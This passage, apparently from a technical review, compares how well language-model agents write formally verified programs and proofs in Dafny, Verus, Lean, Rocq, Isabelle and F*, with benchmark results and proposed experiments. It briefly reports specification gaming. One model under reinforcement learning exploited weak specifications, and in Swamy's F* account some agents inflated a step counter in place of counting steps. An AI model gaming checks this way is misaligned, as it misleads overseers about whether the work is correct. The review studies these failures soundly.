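| GPT-5.4, agent with up to 50 model calls | 95.0% |

The original setup showed the model only its last failed answer and the errors. The agent that replaced it could reason before answering, see its earlier attempts, and search Mathlib for lemmas. With the same model and language, this change raised the success rate from a quarter of the tasks to nearly all of them.

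In 2025, the nine models together solved about 85% of the Dafny tasks from these three sources. GPT-5.4 solved more in Lean, 95%, but with a much larger budget. Yao didn't give it the same help in Dafny, and that help would presumably have raised its score there too. The 27% for Lean therefore understates what models can now do, but the 95% doesn't show that they do as well in Lean as in Dafny.

### Runs with models from late 2026

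Verus scores also depend on the setup. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 competitive-programming problems with specifications, Rust programs and Verus proofs. In one test, the model receives the specification and the program and writes only the proof. GPT-5.5, the best of ten models, succeeded on 13.8% of the problems at its first attempt. On a representative subset of 200 problems, it reached 48.5% after ten repair rounds, compared with 20.5% after ten independent attempts without error messages.

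Five months later, newer models had nearly solved the same task in Lean. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, used Rust-Prover, a tool they had developed themselves. It works in three steps:

1. A converter or an AI agent restates the Verus specification in Rust-Prover's own format.
2. A translator turns the Rust program and the specification into Lean, where the specification becomes one or more theorems.
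3. An agent writes the Lean proof, and Lean's kernel checks it.

Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems in the version tested. The agent could use up to 40 official checks per theorem but never needed more than seven, and 71% of the proofs passed on the first check. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

The developers also ran the benchmark's Verus task with Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 49 within ten attempts, 18 of them on the first. In Lean, 47 of those problems corresponded to 65 theorems. The model proved all of these theorems, 50 of them at the first official check.

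The first-attempt figures, 77% in Lean and 36% in Verus, measure different things. The Lean agent could test drafts without limit before an official check. It also had the English problem descriptions and other accepted proofs to work from, while in the Verus run the model only submitted answers and received error messages. On the other hand, the Verus proofs had been public since May, so Opus 5.5 may have been trained on them. Serbanuta and colleagues point out these differences themselves.

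Both final success rates are too close to 100% to be used to rank the languages. Serbanuta and colleagues conclude that proof generation is no longer a bottleneck when a model can use Lean's feedback. Their Verus run suggests that Verus's feedback works almost as well.

Other recent models did about as well in Lean on a sample of ten theorems. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten at every reasoning setting. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, but its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting above the lowest.

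These results cover proofs for existing programs. When a model also writes the program, it can choose one that is easier to verify, but it has to find the algorithm too. There seem to be no published AlgoVeri scores for these newer models, so it's unclear whether Dafny would keep its lead on matched problems. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 verified 37 graph and other complex algorithms in Dafny, but these don't form a fixed test with a success rate.

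### Rocq and Isabelle

The best recent success rates for Rocq are also close to 100%. Kan, Kan and Ertel (*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. Proofs in Iris can take an expert hours or days. They deleted the proof of each lemma and asked an agent to write a new one without access to the internet or the project's history. After each failed attempt, the agent saw the error and the remaining goal, and it could retry up to 30 times.

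The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules, 79.2% of them on the first attempt. It also proved all 217 lemmas from a verification of Rust's standard libraries and all 318 from a library about regular languages. Rango, an earlier system, had proved only about one in eight of the regular-language lemmas. Earlier Rocq systems typically proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their own benchmarks.

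These rates aren't comparable with those from the vericoding benchmark or AlgoVeri. Human experts had already chosen the definitions and divided the theory into lemmas, so the agent filled in one proof at a time with all the surrounding material available. The original proofs may also have been in Opus 4.7's training data. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial cases, the new proofs differ from the originals, but a model can reproduce a memorized argument in different words.

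Their test in Lean addresses the second concern better. They took 72 lemmas that volunteers had not yet carried over from the Rocq version of Iris to an unfinished Lean version, so the lemmas had no Lean proofs, though Rocq proofs of the same theory existed. The agent proved all 72, 90.3% of them at the first attempt. It also proved everything in the corresponding Rocq files, 75.5% at the first attempt. The Lean version divides the same material into 72 lemmas instead of 49, and smaller lemmas are easier to prove, so the higher first-attempt rate isn't evidence that Lean is easier.

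Isabelle has large collections of proofs for testing models, including the Archive of Formal Proofs, but there seems to be no comparable result for a 2026 model. No aligned benchmark of verified programs appears to include Isabelle or Rocq either. PutnamBench has versions of its competition problems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, but these are mathematical theorems, and the benchmark has no version in an auto-active language.

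## Whether the gap comes from the languages or from training and search

Models did best in Dafny on AlgoVeri's matched problems. Each model had the same number of repair rounds in every language, so easier problems or extra attempts can't explain Dafny's lead there. The cause matters when choosing a language for a model, because better training or tools could remove a disadvantage that comes from how people use Lean, but not one built into the language.

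The main explanations predict different things, although several could be partly true at once:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Solver automation | Dafny and Verus, which share Z3, both beat Lean, mostly on proofs the solver can finish alone. |
| Simpler types and memory | Dafny beats Verus, because models make fewer type and ownership errors. |
| Training data | Models do best with whatever they have seen most, and training raises scores in a language that hasn't changed. |
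| Prompts and tools | The same model does much better in a language once it can search libraries and test drafts. |
| Compute | Lean catches up as the budget for each problem grows. |

### What the language contributes

Dafny's solver helps, but on mathematics the two languages' automation is fairly close. In the miniF2F-Dafny experiment, Lean's `grind` tactic alone proved 79 problems, and Dafny without hints proved 95. `grind` may be weaker on programs. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tried it on 183 theorems about small programs from *Verina* (2025), a Lean benchmark, and it proved 33. Measuring the solver's contribution would require a count of how many of the same programs Dafny verifies without annotations, and there seems to be none.

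Verus and Dafny both use the Z3 solver, so the solver can't be why Verus trails. Zhao and colleagues point to Dafny's mathematical integers and automatic memory management, which let a model ignore overflow and ownership. This plausibly explains Dafny's lead over Verus, but not its lead over Lean, which also has both features.

Zhao and colleagues also mention that there is little Verus code to train on. A model may keep making syntax errors in Verus because Rust's rules are hard for it or because it was trained on too few examples. AlgoVeri's results fit either explanation.

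Lean has plenty of training data, but most of it is mathematics. Results on the vericoding benchmark's two sets of NumPy tasks suggest that familiarity matters a great deal. Models did about equally well on both sets in Dafny, but in Lean they did far worse on the set that relied on a new feature. Lean uses the same kernel for both sets, so the drop must come from the form of the specifications or from the models' lack of practice with it.

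More compute doesn't close the gap by itself. Zhao and colleagues gave four open-weight models one run per problem and then ten. Scores rose in both languages, but Dafny's lead over Lean grew for all four models, from between 3 and 15 percentage points to between 12 and 29.

### How Goedel-Code-Prover searches for a proof

Repeating a whole attempt is a crude way to use compute. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model to break a Lean theorem into lemmas and prove each one separately. Several of these researchers had also worked on AlgoVeri.

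One of their examples is a function that finds the only number in a list that appears once, when every other number appears twice. The theorem says that the function meets this specification. The model might propose one lemma about the unique number (filtering the list for it leaves one element) and another about the rest (filtering for any of them leaves two). The system accepts such a split only if it passes two checks:

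1. Lean accepts a proof of the original theorem that uses every proposed lemma.
2. A random tester finds no counterexample to any lemma in up to 1,000 trials.

Without the random test, the model could "prove" the theorem from an impossible lemma and leave itself a task that nobody can complete.

A split that passes both checks receives a score for how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem. Let *d* be the number of logical and program operators in the theorem, and *d*₁ to *d*ₖ the numbers in its *k* lemmas. The score *S* is

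```
D = T · log( exp(d₁/T) + … + exp(dₖ/T) )
S = max( 1 − D/d, 0 )
```

When the constant *T* is small, *D* is close to the size of the largest lemma. In the example, the theorem has 18 operators and the lemmas have 7 and 8. With *T* = 1, *D* is about 8.3 and *S* is about 0.54. A lemma that restated the theorem would score 0.

The search repeatedly splits the goal with the most operators, for up to 128 steps or until another split would leave more than 32 lemmas. The model then writes a proof of each lemma and revises it up to 128 times, using Lean's error messages. Each run is limited to 30 minutes. On Verina, one run per task solved 29.1% of the tasks, and 32 independent runs per task solved 68.8%.

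The model started as Qwen3-8B, a general open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate 281,000 splits and 151,000 completed proofs produced by two larger models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 Flash. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with *S* as the reward for a split, while it kept imitating successful proofs. This stage added only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points on Verina, in a single training run.

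The search seems to have mattered more than the training. Gemini-3 Flash solved 19.6% of Verina when it wrote whole proofs. In the same framework, it solved 54.4% when GPT-5.2-Pro proposed the lemmas, though neither model had special training. Using the trained model both to propose lemmas and to prove them raised the figure to 68.8%. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B rose from 20.1% to 44.9% with the search alone.

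### Comparing 62.3% in Lean with 40.3% in Dafny

Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.3% of AlgoVeri's Lean tasks. Li and colleagues compare this with the published results for Gemini-3 Flash, which proved 40.3% in Dafny and 7.8% in Lean. They warn that the systems did not use equal compute, so the 22-point lead over Gemini-3 Flash's Dafny result doesn't show which system is more efficient.

Goedel-Code-Prover may have searched far more than Gemini did on each problem. Gemini had one attempt per problem, with 15 rounds of repair. A single run of Goedel-Code-Prover can include 128 splitting steps and, with 32 lemmas, 4,096 attempts at proving them. Li and colleagues used 32 runs per problem. The time limit presumably stops most runs well short of the maximum, and each call to such a small model takes little compute, but there is no common measure of compute for the two systems.

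The tasks also differed. Gemini had to write both the program and the proof, while Goedel-Code-Prover only had to prove that a given program met its specification. AlgoVeri supplies specifications without programs, so GPT-5.2 wrote the programs for Goedel-Code-Prover, and Li and colleagues checked them by hand.

Giving a model the program saves it work but can make the task impossible, because the program may contain a bug that the model could have avoided by writing its own. The random tester found counterexamples to 14 of the 77 theorems, which means that the program or the specification was wrong in those cases. Goedel-Code-Prover proved 48 of the other 63, or 76%.

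AlgoVeri's filter lowered Gemini's Dafny score from 55.8% to 40.3%. The filter rightly removes answers that bypass the proof, but it also removes answers that verify a simpler algorithm than the one requested, which can't happen when the program is fixed. A fairer Dafny score for this comparison would therefore be between 40.3% and 55.8%, which puts Lean's lead at 6.5 to 22 points before any adjustment for compute.

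The result is still good evidence that 7.8% was far below what models can achieve in Lean. It can't show that Lean is better than Dafny, because nobody gave a Dafny system the same training and search.

### Verina and its faulty entries

Verina contains 189 hand-checked programming tasks, each with a specification, a program and tests. In September 2025, the nine general models in the vericoding study together solved about a quarter of the Verina tasks in Lean, but they had to write the programs as well as prove them correct. Two companies have since reported nearly complete success at proving Verina's own programs correct, in Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* and Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026).

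| System | Result on Verina | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash, whole proofs | 19.6% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B with search | 44.9% | Li and colleagues |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% | Li and colleagues |
| Aristotle | 132 of 183 (72%) | Sosso and colleagues |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | 136 of 183 (74%) | Sosso and colleagues |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, built on Claude Code | 159 of 183 (87%) | Sosso and colleagues |
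| Aristotle | 160 proved and 23 disproved, of 189 (96.8%) | Harmonic, its developer |
| Aleph | 100% | Logical Intelligence, its developer |

Newer models account for only part of the rise. Even with 128 attempts, GPT-5.3-Codex, from 2026, proved less than 20% of Verina when it had to write whole proofs without seeing Lean's errors. Most of the systems with higher scores could check their work and revise it.

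Harmonic's 96.8% counts disproofs as successes. According to *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025), a forum post on behalf of the company, Aristotle proved 160 theorems (84.7%) and disproved another 23 by finding counterexamples. Finding a counterexample is useful, but it is not the same as proving a program correct. Li and colleagues' random tester also disproved 23 Verina tasks, presumably mostly the same ones.

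In the independent test, Aristotle proved 28 fewer theorems than Harmonic reported. The time allowed or the version of Aristotle may have differed. Sosso and colleagues identified only six faulty entries, which they excluded, leaving 183. Two had the wrong logic in the specification, two had a bug in the program, and two lacked a precondition. The researchers may have used a different version of Verina from Harmonic's, and Verina's maintainers have since corrected some of the errors.

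Aleph's 100% is harder to interpret. No sound prover can prove a false theorem, so either disproofs counted as successes or Aleph ran on a corrected version of the benchmark. Logical Intelligence doesn't say which. It says that the benchmark's creators independently confirmed the result, but the creators don't appear to have published their own statement.

### A Lean benchmark with 80 faulty specifications

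Errors in another Lean benchmark, CLEVER, are more directly relevant to the gap with Dafny. CLEVER has 161 tasks based on HumanEval, a collection of Python problems. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of CLEVER's specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted all the findings. The most common fault was writing "and" where the meaning required "if". For example, "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest element" might become "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest element". No program can satisfy the second version when the list is empty.

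The vericoding benchmark took the Lean tasks for its HumanEval comparison from CLEVER, so CLEVER's faulty specifications must account for some of the 85-point gap between Dafny and Lean in that comparison. But much of the gap came from the models and their setup, because agents have since done far better on CLEVER, even with the faulty specifications included. With Lean's feedback, library search and an hour per task, GPT-5.4 wrote and proved programs for 105 of the 161 specifications (65%), including 72 of the 78 without a known fault (92%).

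These agents used newer models as well as better tools, but the tools and the ability to keep working probably mattered more. When Yao repeated the vericoding benchmark's original method in Lean with reasoning switched off, new closed models from American companies scored about as well as their predecessors. GPT-5.4 improved greatly only when it ran as an agent with reasoning switched on.

### Reinforcement learning and search in both families

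Models also get better at writing Dafny with training. Tan trained open-weight models by reinforcement learning, rewarding output that Dafny's compiler and verifier accepted. On a set of programming problems, the reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

Much of this gain came from models exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and, during training, gave the model the verifier's feedback and let it try again. On the remaining tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

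This 21-point gain is much larger than the one to three points that reinforcement learning added to Goedel-Code-Prover, but it doesn't show that Dafny is easier to learn. Goedel-Code-Prover had already been trained to imitate 432,000 examples from stronger models, which left less for reinforcement learning to add. The tasks and base models also differed.

Tan improved proof search in Lean without changing the model. The system split a theorem into smaller goals, used Lean's feedback on each, and revised failed proofs. On a pilot set from the vericoding benchmark, the success rate rose from 46.2% with direct repair to 69.2%. On Verina, splitting and revising proofs solved 7 of 42 tasks that had remained unsolved. Results on a new benchmark drawn from a real cryptography library were still weak.

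A single agent that keeps working can outperform a more elaborate search. Yao tested two kinds of tree search in Lean, both with a controlling agent that chose which line of work to continue. One branched from partly finished proofs and the other from each subagent's full working history. The search that branched from histories solved a wider range of moderately difficult tasks than a single agent did, and generated less text. The single agent did better on the hardest tasks, where uninterrupted work helped most.

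Auto-active languages have also gained from working on smaller pieces, as the local lemmas in Schwarz and the case splits in ProofSaX showed. Splitting a proof into lemmas therefore helps outside Lean too, although the most heavily trained system that does this works in Lean.

### Why so much of the investment is in Lean

Lean became the main language for automated mathematics before many people used language models to verify software with it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Yao attributes Lean's position to its support for both programs and proofs, its large mathematical library, and tools that let other software read the proof state.

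Much of this work is reusable. The LeanDojo toolkit, for example, extracts pairs of proof states and tactics from Mathlib, so one long proof yields many training examples. A company that has already trained a model on Lean and built servers to check its answers can try proofs about software without starting again in another language. Logical Intelligence describes Aleph as a step towards generating verified code, although its best-known results are in mathematics.

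Another attraction is the small kernel that checks proofs. A model that makes millions of attempts to get a proof accepted may stumble on a fault in the checker, and a small checker has less code that could contain one. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing Lean. They also rejected any proof that relied on Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel.

According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, Aleph had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench by 25 August 2026, at an average of about six hours and $74 per problem. The most expensive problem cost $1,469. A Dafny score based on a few rounds of repair is weak evidence of what Dafny could achieve with that kind of budget.

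### Whether mathematical skill carries over to programs

Specialised mathematical provers, on their own, show little sign that skill in mathematics carries over easily to software. If it did, the investment in them would give Lean a lasting advantage for software as well. Kimina-Prover-72B was the strongest open model of its kind on miniF2F, but in Sosso and colleagues' test it proved only 34 of the 183 Verina theorems, one more than `grind`. It had a single attempt and received no error messages, so the test probably understates what it could do with feedback.

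Li and colleagues gave four mathematical provers 128 attempts at each of 427 program theorems. The best prover, BFS-Prover-V2, proved 23.8% of them. The researchers suggest three reasons for the low scores. First, hardly any text explains how to prove that a program meets its specification, whereas textbooks and websites cover mathematical proofs. Second, each program defines its own functions, so libraries have no lemmas about them. Third, proofs about programs rely more on induction over lists and less on algebra, so different tactics are useful.

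However, general models did no better under the same conditions, so specialising in mathematics wasn't a particular disadvantage. Aristotle, built for olympiad problems, proved 72% of the sound Verina theorems in the independent test. Sosso and colleagues attribute the strongest agents' success mainly to their access to Lean's feedback during search. Skill in using Lean may therefore carry over better than knowledge of mathematics does.

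Logical Intelligence denies that training on theorems gives a system general reasoning ability. It reports that Aleph solved 94% of VeriSoftBench, a set of 100 tasks from real software, compared with 69% for Aristotle. These are the company's own figures, and it's impossible to tell from them how much of Aleph's success came from mathematical training. A direct test would train one copy of a model on mathematical proofs and another on the same amount of unrelated material, then test both on the same program proofs.

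### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out why Dafny leads, researchers would have to give the same model the same problems in each language, and equalise the help it receives. No published study seems to have done this. AlgoVeri matched the problems, the model and the number of repair rounds, but not the training or the tools. A fuller experiment would need the following:

- Problems whose specifications mean the same in Dafny, Verus and Lean, with an expert proof in each language to show that every task is possible. The solutions should be unpublished. In half of the trials, the model would receive the program, so that writing programs and proving them don't get mixed up.
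- Equivalent tools, including library search, a tester for false lemmas and unlimited checks of drafts. The model would see proof states in Lean, and the failed condition and a record of the solver's work in Dafny and Verus.
- The same training effort, starting from the same base model. Li and colleagues' method could serve for all three languages, since Dafny and Verus can also check whether a theorem follows from proposed lemmas.
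- The same total cost, which must include the checker's computing time as well as the model's. Otherwise Dafny would get Z3's work for free.

To find the cause of the gap, researchers would start with an ordinary model and plain error messages, then add the tools, the training and larger budgets, separately and in combination. If the tools alone closed the gap, the likely cause would be poor access to feedback. If the gap closed only after training, the models had probably lacked suitable examples. If Dafny still led at every budget with the tools and training in place, that would suggest the language itself was the cause.

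Two further variants could show which part of the language matters. Restricting the Dafny programs to fixed-width integers would show how much of Dafny's lead over Verus comes from simpler arithmetic. Giving Lean a tactic that calls an SMT solver would test how much of Dafny's lead over Lean comes from automation.

The base model would already have seen more of some languages than others, which would give those languages an advantage. Researchers could reduce this advantage by changing the keywords and library names in all three so that none looked familiar, though a model might still recognise the underlying ideas.

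The experiment would also have to be larger than AlgoVeri. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two success rates near 50%, it would need about 400 problems per language if the samples are independent. Using the same problems in every language could reduce that number. The problems would have to be hard, because Claude Opus 5.5 has already solved nearly all of the longest VeriContest proofs in both Verus and Lean.

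## Languages that combine solver automation with interactive proof

Lean has tactics that call an SMT solver, and F* users can write tactics for obligations that Z3 can't prove. Auto-active and interactive languages are therefore two ends of a range, with several designs in between. These intermediate designs are appealing targets for a language model because a solver can prove the routine obligations, while the model works on the rest with a proof state to read.

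### One obligation in Lean and Isabelle

The loop in the upper-bound function must preserve its invariant, and in Lean this requirement can be stated as an ordinary theorem. For brevity, the version below treats the array as a function `a` from positions to integers and describes the loop body only by saying that the new bound `ub'` is at least as large as both the old bound and the current element.

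```lean
theorem preserves (a : Nat → Int) (i : Nat) (ub ub' : Int)
    (inv : ∀ j, j < i → a j ≤ ub)
    (h1 : ub ≤ ub') (h2 : a i ≤ ub') :
    ∀ j, j < i + 1 → a j ≤ ub' := by
  grind
```

The `grind` tactic works much like a small SMT solver written in Lean. It negates the goal, adds the instance of `inv` that it needs and splits on whether `j < i`, as Z3 did for the Dafny version. But `grind` records a reason for every step and combines these into a proof term, which the kernel checks. A bug in `grind` can therefore make a proof fail, but it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. When `grind` fails, Lean prints the facts and equalities it had collected and any limits it had reached.

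Another tactic, lean-smt, leaves the search to the external solver cvc5. It translates the goal into the solver's input format, which has integers but no natural numbers, so `i` and `j` become integers assumed to be non-negative. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" together with a proof. lean-smt then justifies each step of that proof with a Lean theorem or tactic. The kernel checks the resulting term, so nobody has to trust cvc5. The method works only when cvc5 can produce a proof and lean-smt supports every rule in it.

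Isabelle's Sledgehammer first selects lemmas that look relevant to the goal, often a few hundred of the many thousands in the libraries, and sends them with the goal to several external provers at once. If one finds a proof, Sledgehammer extracts the short list of lemmas that the proof used. For this obligation, the list might contain `less_Suc_eq` (`j < i + 1` holds exactly when `j < i` or `j = i`) and `order_trans` (if *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *z*, then *x* ≤ *z*). Sledgehammer then tries to prove the goal again from these lemmas alone, using Isabelle's own methods. One such method is `metis`, a small prover, and the kernel checks every inference it makes. The user receives a line to paste into the file, such as `by (metis assms less_Suc_eq order_trans)`.

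The choice of lemmas may be the most useful part for a model, since models writing interactive proofs often cite lemmas that don't exist.

These tools only partly close the gap in automation. On the miniF2F problems, `grind` alone came fairly close to what Dafny achieved with empty proofs. None of the tools generates loop invariants, and the author usually still has to start the induction in an inductive proof.

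### Loops in Lean with mvcgen

In the example above, somebody had already worked out the obligation. Lean's `mvcgen` tactic derives it from a program. A Lean program can contain loops and variables that change:

```lean
def upperBound (a : Array Int) : Int := Id.run do
  let mut ub := 0
  for x in a do
    if x > ub then ub := x
  return ub
```

The author states the specification as a Hoare triple and supplies the same main loop invariant as in Dafny. `mvcgen` works through the program and leaves the usual three obligations about the invariant as ordinary Lean goals. The author can try `grind` on all three and prove by hand any that it does not solve.

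The model's task is then close to what it would be in Dafny, but slightly smaller, because a `for` loop over an array needs no invariant about the index and no termination measure. `mvcgen` combines proved rules for loops, branches and assignments, so the kernel checks both the individual goals and the proof that they imply the specification, a step that Dafny users have to trust.

At first, models using this style solved only 7.6% of the vericoding benchmark's Hoare-triple tasks in Lean. Evidently, a style can leave a model less work and still be harder for it to use, at least while the style is new.

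### A verifier built inside Lean

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) uses Velvet, a complete auto-active verifier that runs as a Lean library. Velvet methods look much like Dafny methods, with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. Each proof obligation is a Lean theorem, and a machine-checked proof shows that these theorems together imply the method's correctness. "Multi-modal" means that the same tool supports solver automation, interactive proof and random testing.

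One example Velvet program decides whether a number *n* is not prime by trying divisors `i` from 2 upwards while `i * i ≤ n`. Velvet generates 15 obligations, and automated tactics, including `grind` and calls to an SMT solver, prove 14. The remaining obligation is to show that trying divisors up to the square root of *n* is enough to know that *n* is prime. This is true because if *n* = *d* × *e*, then *d* and *e* can't both be larger than the root. In Dafny, the programmer would have to find hints that lead Z3 through this argument, whereas in Velvet they can prove it with any Lean tactic or Mathlib lemma, or give it to an AI prover such as Aristotle.

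The solver tactic determines what the kernel checks. Velvet can call SMT solvers through the translation tool lean-auto, which has a setting that accepts a solver's answer without rebuilding its proof. With that setting, the theorem depends on an extra axiom. Users who want to rely only on the kernel can check for this axiom by having Lean list the axioms behind the final theorem.

Feng and colleagues built LeetProof, a pipeline around Velvet in which a model works from an English description to a verified program. Their main example is a LeetCode problem about checking whether an array is a rotation of a sorted array, such as 4, 1, 2, 3. The specification defines a drop as a position where the next element is smaller, treating the first element as the one after the last. The array qualifies if it has at most one drop.

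1. The model writes the specification and about ten test cases. In the example, an early draft required the array to qualify *if* the result is `true`. Random testing found that `false` then satisfied the postcondition for every array, so a program that always returned `false` would have passed. The final version has "if and only if".
2. The model writes the program and its loop invariants. LeetProof runs the program on random inputs and checks each invariant before the loop and after every pass. It also tries to prove the obligations automatically and searches for counterexamples to those that remain.
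3. The model proves the remaining obligations in Lean, where it can search Mathlib, add lemmas and split a goal into smaller ones.

Automation proved 14 of the 18 obligations in this example. One of the other four is to prove that if the loop has finished and counted at most one drop, the array qualifies. The count is the size of a finite set of positions, so the proof needs the fact that a set with at most one element can't have two different members. Mathlib contains this as `Finset.card_le_one`, and a model that can search the library has a good chance of finding it.

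The pipeline delays formal proof until the last stage because Feng and colleagues had first tried proving the test cases and invariants in Lean, and even simple obligations took too many resources. Random testing found 13 faults in the specifications of the Verina benchmark in 9 minutes, while using Aristotle to check specifications for equivalence took about 8 hours.

Testing misses many faults, however. It found 18 faulty entries in the CLEVER benchmark, while Sosso and colleagues found 80. Many of CLEVER's faults affect only special cases, such as an empty list, and a test reveals such a fault only if its input is an affected case.

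### Velvet against plain Lean

To test the pipeline, Feng and colleagues selected 50 LeetCode problems that suit programs with loops and array access. GPT-5.2 attempted each one twice from the same specification, once through LeetProof and once by writing a Lean function and its proof directly. Each attempt had a budget of $5. Aristotle then tried to complete the unfinished proofs.

| Outcome | LeetProof with Velvet | Plain Lean |
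|---|---|---|
| Proved within $5 | 28 | 17 |
| Proved in total, after Aristotle's attempts | 46 | 40 |
| Program written but never fully proved | 0 | 7 |
| No acceptable program | 4 | 3 |

Of the 50 problems, the Velvet pipeline proved 28 and plain Lean proved 17. The pipeline proved 15 that plain Lean did not, and plain Lean proved four that the pipeline did not. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But 15 of the 50 problems had guided the pipeline's design. On the other 35, the pipeline proved 23 and plain Lean proved 16. Plain Lean proved only one of the 15 that guided the design, so at least three of the four that it alone proved are among these 35. The split there was therefore 10 to 3 or 11 to 4, and equally good methods would produce one at least that uneven about 10% of the time. A repeat with Claude Opus 4.6 on 25 of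 the problems gave 10 to 7, which adds little evidence.

Aristotle's results suggest that part of the advantage is lower cost, since the gap fell from 11 problems to six with a stronger prover and more spending. Velvet also seems to have left easier goals behind. Aristotle completed all 18 of its unfinished proofs but only 23 of plain Lean's 30. According to the paper's text, the Velvet versions of the seven that Aristotle failed in plain Lean were all eventually proved. The paper's table of overlaps shows only five because the pipeline had produced no program for the other two.

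It's hard to tell which part of LeetProof's design helped, because it differs from the plain Lean setup in its imperative style, random tests and separate stages, as well as in how it generates obligations. Feng and colleagues credit the staging. The imperative style was sometimes a disadvantage. In one problem, the program must reverse only the letters in a text and leave other characters in place. A recursive Lean function skips the other characters naturally, while the Velvet version moves two positions towards each other and needs a complicated invariant.

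The comparison also doesn't include Dafny. It is fair evidence that a combined design can beat plain Lean on a small budget, but not that one can beat an ordinary auto-active language, which the "best of both" claim also requires.

### Agents writing F*

F* is the oldest of the six languages to combine solver automation with interactive proof. *What's in a Proof?* (2025) contrasts F*, which puts specifications mainly in types, with Verus, which puts them in special code blocks. For example, `x:int{x > 0}` is the F* type of positive integers, and a function with this return type is accepted only if its result is proved to be positive. Code and proof are therefore closely mixed in F*.

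*Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, ICFP, August 2026) gives what it calls an anecdotal account of agents working in this style. Using a command line and a proof assistant, the agents implemented verified data structures for a standard library, translated unverified code into a formal language while inferring its specification, and moved existing proofs to new frameworks. The human expert described the problems in ordinary language, reviewed the specifications and occasionally supplied a key invariant. The agents produced thousands of lines of checked code, and the researchers conclude that the approach has become practically useful.

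Swamy (2026), in *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, describes giving Claude Opus 4.6 a standard algorithms textbook and a one-line request to pick algorithms from it and prove them correct. Over about a month, the agents wrote more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs for some 50 algorithms. Swamy wrote none of them himself. The agents used Pulse, a language within F* for programs that change memory. Pulse is based on separation logic, in which a function's specification describes only the part of memory the function uses.

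The agents had mastered what Swamy calls the mechanics of low-level proof engineering, but they struggled to prove the right properties. For Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths from a starting point, the first specification guaranteed little more than that the distance from the start to itself is at most 0. A later version ran an unnecessary check at the end and returned its outcome as an extra result. Several rounds of review by agents missed this, and Swamy spotted it himself. Another version proved only that each computed distance was no larger than the true one, which an array of zeros would satisfy. When he asked for proofs about running time, some early versions added one large number to the step counter at the end instead of counting the steps.

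Swamy gave feedback on this algorithm about a dozen times, and the files went through 46 recorded revisions before they had an adequate specification. He estimates that the whole library has around 5,000 lines of specification for people to review. That review wasn't finished when he published the account.

The smallest example has the same problem. F*'s *Getting Started* describes an agent that, for $0.33, wrote a function to reverse a list and proved that applying it twice gives back the original. A function that returns its input unchanged also has this property, so the proof does not show that the function reverses a list.

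Later projects were more ambitious. According to F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, agents have written a verified garbage collector that can replace the one in OCaml 4.14.0 and an implementation of the TLS 1.3 security protocol that can exchange data with OpenSSL. Each exceeds 100,000 lines of F* and Pulse. These are the developers' own accounts of projects that succeeded, so they show that such work is possible but not how often it succeeds.

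These results also give little evidence about the value of combining Z3 with tactics, because Swamy doesn't report how many proofs needed tactics. He does credit the program logic. In Low*, an older framework within F*, a proof about doubly linked lists took a PhD student many months because every step had to account for all of memory. The agents handled such lists fairly quickly in Pulse. A program logic that makes the problem easier to state may help a model more than adding tactics to a solver.

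### Letting an agent choose the translation

Someone still has to write the program in the combined language, and most developers work in languages such as Python or Java. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, August 2026) proposes an alternative: developers keep their own language, and an agent translates each question about a program into a proof language.

His example is a Python function that adds 1 to every number in a list and returns the average. The developer claims that the result equals the original average plus 1. The agent reads the Python documentation and writes a Dafny definition of `sum`. It takes the precondition that the list isn't empty from the function's description, then translates the code and the claim. It also adds two lemmas. One proves by induction that adding 1 to each element raises the sum by the length of the list. The other gives a fact about division that Dafny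 doesn't prove by itself, (*a* + *n*)/*n* = *a*/*n* + 1. Dafny then verifies the whole file. The example uses exact fractions because rounding can make the claim false.

The agent could translate the program into something easier to prove. To prevent this, it must define the library functions and preconditions before it sees the claim. While it translates the code, it is shown syntax and type errors but not failed proofs. Each translated line is tagged with the Python line it came from, and a separate check rejects any later change to those lines or to the claim.

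If Dafny can't prove the claim, the program may still be correct, so the system reports a bug only when it has proved that one exists. Suppose the Python function adds 1 to the total only once instead of once per element. The agent proposes the list [0, 0], for which the function returns 1/2 instead of 1, and Dafny proves that the claim fails on this input.

Lahiri tested the system with GPT-5.6 Sol on 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones. The system proved 72 of the correct programs and found 47 of the bugs. It also "proved" five programs labelled buggy and "refuted" six labelled correct. When it tried to refute each program first, and to prove it only if that failed, it gave the right verdict on 57% of the programs, and 92% of the verdicts it issued were right.

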